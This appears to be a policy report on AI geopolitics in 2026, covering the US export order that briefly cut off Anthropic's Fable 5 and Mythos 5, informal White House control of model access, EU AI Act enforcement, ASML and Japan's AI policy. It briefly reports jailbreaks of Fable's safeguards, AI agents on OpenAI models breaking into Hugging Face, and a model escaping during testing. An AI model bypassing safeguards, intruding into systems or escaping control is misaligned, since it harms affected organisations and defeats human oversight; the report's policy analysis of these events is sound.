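It is doubtful that the law extends this far. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will say access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but argues that this is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of object code. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks some outputs, such as those that help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology.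 But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such outputs.

Commerce's procedure is also in dispute. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. A month later, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still described the legal question as unsettled.

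### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners, known as Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release.

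A researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had extracted malicious answers from Fable within a few hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found another way around the model's safeguards, and its chief executive called the Treasury Secretary about it. According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, the White House asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

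Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, and both models were offline within hours, though Anthropic's older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the problem to be a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that had revealed a few minor software flaws. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

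American officials gave more than one reason for acting. The letter mentioned the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere obtaining the models. In Axios' *Scoop* on the order, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Others suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the government has not published enough to tell which mattered most.

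More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and on 26 June he partly did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

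Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also tested whether other models could produce the technique's most serious result, a working demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. All of them could, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but the other models are public and outsiders can repeat the test. If the finding is right, the order kept allies from a capability they could already get from China.

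In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick got Anthropic to promise to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, computing power for tests, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. None of the published commitments assured foreign governments or customers that the models would remain available.

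### Control without an order

The government limited OpenAI's next model without using export law. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the administration's request and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, because the scheme in Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, was voluntary. Under the scheme, developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. But the Commerce Department had just shut down a rival's models after that rival turned down a request, which must have made refusal less attractive to OpenAI.

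By July the administration was also choosing which companies could have early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two people told CNBC. A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not approve private companies' releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of CNBC's story). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes the same disagreement over whether participation is really voluntary. The rules for joining were still unclear in September, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

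Later that month, the White House informally asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers to stop giving models to Britain's AI Security Institute, arguing that the companies are American and the United States should test their models first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which draws on The Telegraph and Politico. The White House reversed itself within weeks, as Butcher reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

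Informal control is even harder for an ally to contest than an export order. A company can challenge a licence requirement in court, and members of Congress can ask which statute authorises it, but a telephone call from the White House offers no such recourse, especially to a foreign government that is not a party to it.

### Allies and the "trusted partners" talks

European politicians reacted angrily to the June order. A spokesman for the European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access to the model overnight. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back companies such as the French developer Mistral. Some European lawmakers began to talk of an American "kill switch".

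The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian-les-Bains in France. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed with Lutnick an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners". Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites a diplomat who said these could be either countries or companies. If an allied country qualifies, its government can decide which of its hospitals and banks need the model most, but if only companies qualify, Washington chooses among them.

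*G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026) reports that sources defended the idea as a way to share innovations while keeping China behind. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further, saying the technology's potential should be available to all countries. Newsday (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He warned that American companies would lose value if they could switch off access like a light, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

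The leaders did not agree on access. They told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) records that they also endorsed shared data, impartial evaluations and common methods of assessment. These measures would help allies assess an American model, but would not secure their access to it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the words "trusted partners", but the organisations he approved were American.

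The EU then asked the United States directly to guarantee its future access to advanced chips and models. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, made this his main request when he went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. He got no guarantee, not even an informal one, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank.

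Since the G7 talks at Evian, the American administration has taken a larger part in choosing who gets early access to new frontier models, but European customers regained ordinary access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Reiners's claim that American controls have only tightened since the talks is therefore true of early access but not of ordinary use. The allies are better off than they were at Evian, although Washington can still withdraw its permission.

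### What the administration says it wants

The administration presents its policy as a way to spread American technology rather than withhold it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes American leadership partly to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In November, BIS announced its chip rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which says the government wants lawful businesses around the world to use American technology, as long as national security is protected.

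The United States has sometimes loosened controls for commercial reasons. In 2025 it relaxed limits on the sale of Nvidia chips to China because it feared that a stricter policy would only win customers for Huawei.

The Trump administration is much more willing to sell American AI to foreigners than to let them supervise it. Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has dismissed Europe's wish for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive.

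But customers also care whether the supply is reliable. In August, five senators warned the administration that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones depended on an unpredictable process (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order. Share prices can rise for many reasons, but investors had good reason to expect that any developer outside Washington's control would gain customers.

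### Dependence or a hasty mistake

To many Europeans, the June order proved that they depend on one government's decisions. Zach Meyers of CERRE said it highlighted how Europe, Canada and others could end up in an "extremely vulnerable position". There are good grounds for this view, since Commerce withdrew two models from every ally within hours, with no advance notice and no review by other American agencies. Britain received no exemption, although its officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

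Reiners thinks that Europeans have misread the episode. He calls the order a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less damage to its most profitable companies. The order fits his account fairly well. It came with no demand on any foreign government, it cut off Americans too, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days in exchange for security commitments.

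These readings are compatible, because one is about what Washington can do and the other is about what it intended. A British hospital that loses access to a model suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Good intentions offer some reassurance about the future, but they can change with the next dispute or president.

Reiners's argument about cost is weaker than his argument about motive. The June order was so expensive because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and had to drop them all. A company can block customers in one country much more easily, and would lose only that country's revenue. The September request about the British institute was closer to this, since it affected a single ally and cost the developers very little, although its quick reversal suggests that Washington saw some drawback to keeping it in place.

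The June 2026 case is poor evidence of how much harm a longer cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Losing a model that a bank had spent two years building into its systems would be far worse, particularly if the order covered every American developer. The case is also a poor guide to how Washington would behave if it wanted something from an ally in a quarrel over trade or territory, because in June it wanted something only from Anthropic.

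## Europe: market rules and chipmaking equipment

The European Union could not stop the June 2026 cut-off, but it has two things that American AI companies need. The first is a large market, which gives the EU some power over models built elsewhere. The second is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the finest layers of advanced chips. These machines could in theory give Europe power over the whole chip supply, but the United States shares control of them.

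### How a large market exports its rules

A foreign firm that wants European customers must follow European rules for what it sells them. It can sell a different product elsewhere, but selling one product everywhere may be cheaper. People in Brazil or Canada then get a product built to European rules, though their governments had no part in writing them. Bradford (2012) named this process the Brussels Effect. Cookie banners are a familiar example, since many websites ask visitors worldwide for the consent that EU law requires for Europeans.

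Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* distinguishes this "de facto" effect on firms from a "de jure" effect, in which other states pass similar laws. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because multinationals that already follow EU rules don't want to follow conflicting rules at home.

The firm's decision depends on two comparisons. Let P be its profit from European sales before compliance costs, C the cost of complying, S the cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world, and L what it would lose by selling the European version there instead.

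- The firm stays in Europe if **P > C**.
- It sells the European version everywhere if **S > L**.

Suppose P is €400 million and C is €50 million, so the firm stays in the European market. If a separate version for other markets costs €30 million and selling the European version there would lose €10 million in sales (L), the firm sells the European version everywhere. If the separate version needs only a software setting that costs €1 million, the firm sells both. Fines affect whether a firm complies in Europe, but not whether it applies the rules elsewhere. Stricter rules may make firms less likely to apply them abroad, because they raise L.

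In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used Bradford's conditions to forecast the AI Act's influence abroad before it passed. They expected parts of the law to have both de facto and de jure Brussels Effects. Their main conditions are a large market, a capable regulator, customers and suppliers who cannot easily go elsewhere, and products that are costly to make in separate versions for different markets.

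Europe's market is large enough that no leading American developer has abandoned it. But *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* points out that Europe's leverage also depends on producers having limited ability to divert their business to other markets. AI companies are short of computing power, and a company that cannot serve all its customers could leave Europe and use the same chips to serve Americans. Leaving would therefore cost it less than its European revenue suggests, at least while the shortage lasts.

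Regulatory capacity is a weaker point for Europe. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford called building this capacity a conscious choice, since a large market does not create a regulator unless the state builds one. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. These teams have to check the work of companies with thousands of employees.

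EU duties on AI models should spread to other markets more readily than duties on the products built from them. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a developer that tests and secures a model to meet EU rules has in effect done so for every market. But a company can easily label a chatbot or remove a feature in some countries and not others.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

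The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks. The AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

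Every provider must document how it trained and tested its model, give other companies what they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. An open-weight model as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro could well fall outside the exemption.

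Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must also evaluate their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from theft or intrusion.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed by July 2026, and no Chinese developer is on the list. The code therefore covers most of the leading closed models but almost none of the best open-weight ones. Companies that have not signed have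 the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the rest of the Act. Its preamble says compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that assess products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

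| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | In force since February 2025; the Omnibus added sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | In force since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December |
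| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI Office now also oversees certain systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Because of the delays, nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that the high-risk rules would spread through products such as medical devices and software for managing workers.

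### Enforcement since August 2026

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating steps the AI Office can take. First, it can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

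The European Commission enforces these rules directly, whereas 27 national authorities share enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and some of them have been slow and short of staff. A provider can settle a case by offering binding commitments, as companies do in competition law.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It already had an incident to ask about, since agents running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July. In September, a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where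 they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to verify the companies' answers itself.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, which could put an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory outside the AI Office's authority. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a systemic-risk model, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. The argument for coverage is stronger if some version of the model was already on sale than if the model was purely experimental.

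A recall would also take a model away from European hospitals and companies, much as Washington did in June, while everyone else kept it. It could not retrieve published weights. Fines do less harm to Europeans, but they invite American retaliation. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The AI Office is most likely to get results from its power to demand information and test models, which does little harm to European users.

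### Whether firms and governments have followed

The most widely quoted evidence that the Act has spread comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined disclosures by 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. Only 13% of the companies examined had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. Together, these percentages imply that about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample, cite the Act and are based outside the EU.

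A company can also cite the Act without changing its products because of it. Many of the 96 firms probably have to comply anyway, since the Act binds foreign firms that sell into the EU. As one would expect, interest is greatest among American IT companies, and one in five of those in the sample mention the Act. The foundation concludes that the effect is visible but "not yet broad-based", which fits its data.

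The EU AI Act also affects firms it does not cover. A bank in Munich that buys software from a supplier in Nairobi may contractually require the supplier to document and monitor it, because the bank needs the information for its own compliance. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares four African countries, calls this contractual exposure and distinguishes it from being legally subject to the Act. The supplier can refuse the clause but may lose the customer.

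Other companies have kept products out of Europe or made special versions for it. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta refused to license its image-reading Llama models to companies based in the EU, and Apple held back Apple Intelligence features there for months. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes the same pattern across EU digital law, with some firms redesigning their services only for European users.

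These companies were mostly objecting to privacy and competition law, so the cases are weak evidence about the AI Act. They do show that companies can often split AI products between markets at little expense. Meta's case is especially strong evidence of this because Meta split access to a model, not just a feature, and did so through the licence without training a new model.

Few governments have copied the Act. Around 2025, CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found Peru closest to the European model, with Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws. But Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and Brazil's Senate had approved a version softened under industry pressure. Norway is adopting the Act because it belongs to the EU's single market, while Switzerland has chosen narrower changes. South Korea's law borrows the Act's language of risk and transparency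 but does not require its inspections before launch, and it caps fines at 30 million won (about €21,000). Vietnam passed a law with risk tiers in December 2025.

The EU's influence on American states is harder to judge. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which the EU code also expects. But the companies had already promised such frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit, so California and the EU may both have drawn on industry practice.

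Some critics do not want the Act to spread. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" that raises costs for firms in poorer countries. ITIF is a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies and would prefer lighter rules everywhere. Its complaint still has some merit, because rules that spread through market access come from one bloc, and the Nairobi supplier had no vote on them. Europe's market makes the world more multipolar by adding a second rule-maker beside Washington, but it does not give other countries a say in the rules.

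### ASML's machines

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines that print with it. TSMC needs these machines to make leading AI chips for Nvidia and others. ASML also dominates the market for advanced deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips.

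The Dutch government, the EU and the United States all influence who may buy the machines. The Dutch government issues the export licences and has never allowed an EUV machine to go to China. The EU sets a common list of goods with military uses, but member states can require licences for other goods to protect public security. The Netherlands did so for its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September 2023, after months of American pressure.

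Washington claims authority over exports of ASML's machines because American export law covers some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. ASML builds its EUV light sources in San Diego. In October 2023 the United States used this law to restrict some older ASML models that Dutch rules did not yet cover. The Dutch took over the licensing of those models a year later. In December 2024 Washington exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a wider rule on foreign-made equipment because they had comparable controls. The Dutch government thus kept control of its export licensing, partly by adopting much of the policy Washington wanted.

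The EU has tried to protect Europe's freedom to set its own chip controls. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections to EU membership of Pax Silica after informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American controls, including those on ASML's machines. These guarantees offer some protection, but Washington could still press the Dutch directly.

In principle, the Netherlands meets the test for a pole, because nobody could equip a new factory for the most advanced chips if it stopped exports. But stopping them would do Europe serious harm. ASML would lose its main customers, the United States could withhold the light sources, and Europe would soon run short of chips. The effect would also be slow, because installed machines would keep working as long as they had spare parts and servicing. Europe could threaten something smaller, such as delaying licences or service for particular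 customers. So far it has used the chokepoint mainly to carry out a policy towards China that the United States wanted, and it has not obtained guaranteed access to American models in return.

### Europe's attempt to build its own capacity

European governments have been promising their own computing power since before the June cut-off. GIGA (2025), a Hamburg research institute, was among those that urged the EU to back its rules with data centres and funding for start-ups. The main projects are at very different stages.

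| Project | Money | Computing power | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories, public computing centres for researchers and companies | About €10 billion from the EU and member states for 2021–27, including supercomputers | 19 sites | Chosen between December 2024 and October 2025 |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | €500 million | About 24,000 Nvidia processors | Opened September 2025 |
| AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund, meant to attract private money | Four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Announced February 2025 |
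| Mistral, French model developer | €1.7 billion raised, including €1.3 billion from ASML | Site near Paris planned for 18,000 Nvidia processors | Site announced June 2025, money raised September 2025 |

The JUPITER supercomputer is the clearest example of computing capacity that Europe has delivered, and AI developers share it with scientists. It has about 5% as many processors as the half a million that five gigafactories would hold. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, but it did not open the formal competition that year as planned. A site chosen in 2026 would be unlikely to be running before 2027 or 2028.

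The gigafactory fund is also small by American standards. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, many times the size of the whole fund. Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, gives the region a supplier that Washington cannot simply order to cut off access, but it depends on Nvidia chips and has raised far less than its American rivals. ASML, Europe's most important chip company, became Mistral's largest shareholder, but its investment does not give Mistral any chips.

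In April 2025 the Commission promised a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Such legislation is slow; the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Member states also disagree about what sovereignty requires. France wanted an EU security label for cloud services to shut out providers subject to foreign law, while the Netherlands and others feared losing good American services. A 2024 draft dropped this exclusion. In November 2026 the Commission was still preparing a blueprint for an industrial AI strategy.

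CERRE advises against trying to match the United States and China. It argues that Europe would gain more from using AI across its economy than from competing for geopolitical advantage, and that the EU should combine moderate rules with more competition among suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft supported the research, and both would lose business to a state-backed European cloud. Even so, given the spending figures, Europe seems unlikely to match either country soon.

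### Whether regulation is to blame

Many business leaders blame Europe's weakness on its rules. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the Commission in 2024 that the EU had around 100 technology-focused laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Small firms suffer most, because they spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over fewer sales. Mert Demirer and colleagues found in 2024 that two years after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did less computing than comparable American ones. The Omnibus preamble's admission that the AI Act was unexpectedly burdensome also supports the critics.

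The timing makes the AI Act a poor explanation for Europe's low AI investment. Europe was far behind before the Act existed, and most of the high-risk rules have never applied. Investors may have reacted to the 2021 proposal, but Britain and Japan, which have no such law, have not done obviously better. Britain left the EU before the Act, and its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Japan regulates AI lightly and attracts little private investment in it.

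Draghi's report gives other causes at least as much weight. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal for data centres. Growing companies struggled to raise large sums at home, and nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. A company that expands from France to Germany still faces different tax, insolvency and employment laws. Some of these barriers are regulations, but they are national rules, so repealing the AI Act would not remove them.

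Regulation probably hinders Europe's use of AI more than its training of frontier models. Hospital suppliers and makers of hiring software are directly subject to the high-risk rules, and a delay until December 2027 is worth significant money to them. For a company training a frontier model, the paperwork is fairly light compared with the billions it needs for chips and power. Mistral signed the code of practice and still raised €1.7 billion two months after the code was published.

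## Japan and India: influence without a leading model

Neither Japan nor India has followed the EU in putting binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and neither has a model near the frontier. Japan's influence comes mainly from what its companies supply to chip factories and from voluntary international rules it helped start. India has about twice as many internet users as the EU, several million software workers, and a record of making foreign firms follow its payment rules.

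### Japan's place in the chip supply

Factories that use ASML's EUV machines also depend on Japanese suppliers at several steps. Before a machine prints a pattern, other equipment coats the silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all of the coating equipment for EUV, and a few Japanese companies, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, make most of the photoresist. Lasertec makes the tools that use EUV light to check the masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. Most advanced processors also contain an insulating film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Japan has about half of the world market for chip materials and about 30% of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to industry estimates.

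Withholding materials would hurt a chip factory sooner than withholding machines would. A factory uses up its photoresist and cannot stockpile much, because the chemical spoils within months.

Japan tried a mild version of this in July 2019, when it tightened licensing for photoresist and two other chip chemicals bound for South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running because Tokyo approved some shipments and the companies found other sellers and helped local firms make substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, some of its suppliers had lost business for good. The case suggests that Japan can use the chokepoint only a few times before customers find a way around it. It doesn't show that the chokepoint is weak, since a full embargo would have done far more damage.

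Since then Japan has mostly used its position alongside Washington. In July 2023 it began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, after American officials had pressed it to match their own controls on China. A state-backed fund bought JSR the following year, which keeps the largest photoresist maker under Japanese ownership. The government is also putting trillions of yen into Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce leading-edge chips in 2027. But Japan is itself vulnerable to Chinese export controls. Its manufacturers buy most of their rare earths from China, which in January 2026 banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone who helps strengthen them.

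### Domestic models and SoftBank's money

NTT, NEC, SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks all develop Japanese language models. Most are small, strong in Japanese and cheap to run; NTT's tsuzumi 2 needs only one graphics processor. Since 2024 the industry ministry, METI, has helped pay for developers' computing through its GENIAC programme. Some of the models are only partly domestic, since two Tokyo companies, ABEJA and ELYZA, have built Japanese models on the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

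Japan's largest AI investor has invested mostly outside Japan. By early 2026, SoftBank had committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, about sixty times the private AI investment Japan attracted in 2024. The stake gives SoftBank a share of OpenAI's value, but it gives the Japanese government no right to OpenAI's models. An export order against OpenAI like the one against Anthropic would have cut off even SoftBank's own engineers in Tokyo from those models.

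### The AI Promotion Act and the Basic Plan

Japan's AI Promotion Act of June 2025 places most of its duties on the government. Under Article 7 of the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), businesses "must cooperate" with official measures. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give guidance and advice based on its findings.

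Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no fines. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, the government may publish the name of a company that breaks its obligations. The Act does not mention naming, so this power presumably comes from Article 16, which refers to providing information and taking "other necessary measures". The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, can only ask private companies to cooperate, whereas the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and fine it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that legislators deliberately left out strict rules and penalties because Japan had low AI adoption and investment and they wanted companies to experiment.

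The Act also requires the cabinet to adopt a national AI plan. The cabinet approved the first in December 2025 and a second less than seven months later, because AI agents had developed so quickly. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) reports that Japan's gaps with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. It prioritizes "vertical AI", built for one industry from that industry's own data, and "physical AI", which controls robots and vehicles. Japan has long experience in manufacturing and robotics, so this is a more promising choice than trying to outspend OpenAI.

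The plan aims to give Japan "strategic autonomy", meaning it avoids excessive dependence on any one country or company, and "strategic indispensability", meaning it supplies semiconductors, equipment and materials that other countries need. The government calls the combination "open AI sovereignty" and plans to keep using foreign models. Its own AI service for 180,000 officials, GENAI, is supposed to let ministries choose between models so that losing one supplier would not stop their work.

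The government also promises to review the AI Promotion Act in light of the most capable models and to hire more technical staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute. Japan does accept penalties in some cases. A 2026 amendment to its privacy law lets companies share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work, and it penalises those who break the conditions.

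### The Hiroshima AI Process, step by step

Japan's main contribution to international AI rules began in May 2023, when it chaired the G7 summit in Hiroshima. The leaders started a process on generative AI there. *The Gender Code* (2025) lists its four parts as an analysis of risks and opportunities, guiding principles, a code of conduct and joint projects. The leaders adopted the full package that December.

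The twelve guiding principles apply to everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and include finding and reducing risks, reporting incidents, authenticating content and protecting personal data. The code of conduct applies only to organisations that develop advanced systems, and sets out actions for eleven of the principles. Developers should test a model before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish the model's capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect the weights from theft and help users to recognise AI-generated content. Much of this resembles the promises the White House obtained from American companies in July 2023. Japan's influence therefore lay more in getting seven governments to adopt a common text than in shaping its content.

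In February 2025, at the G7's request, the OECD opened a reporting system that provided the first way to see whether companies followed the code. A company answers a questionnaire built around the eleven actions, attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and reports again every year. OECD staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work (OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*), but they do not check whether the answers are true.

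The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in October and November 2026. Of the 2026 reports, ten came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years. Infosys is the only Indian participant, and there are no Chinese participants. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations, including Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral, pledged in May to use a new version of the questionnaire, but at the end of November the OECD's list had no 2026 report from any of these three companies.

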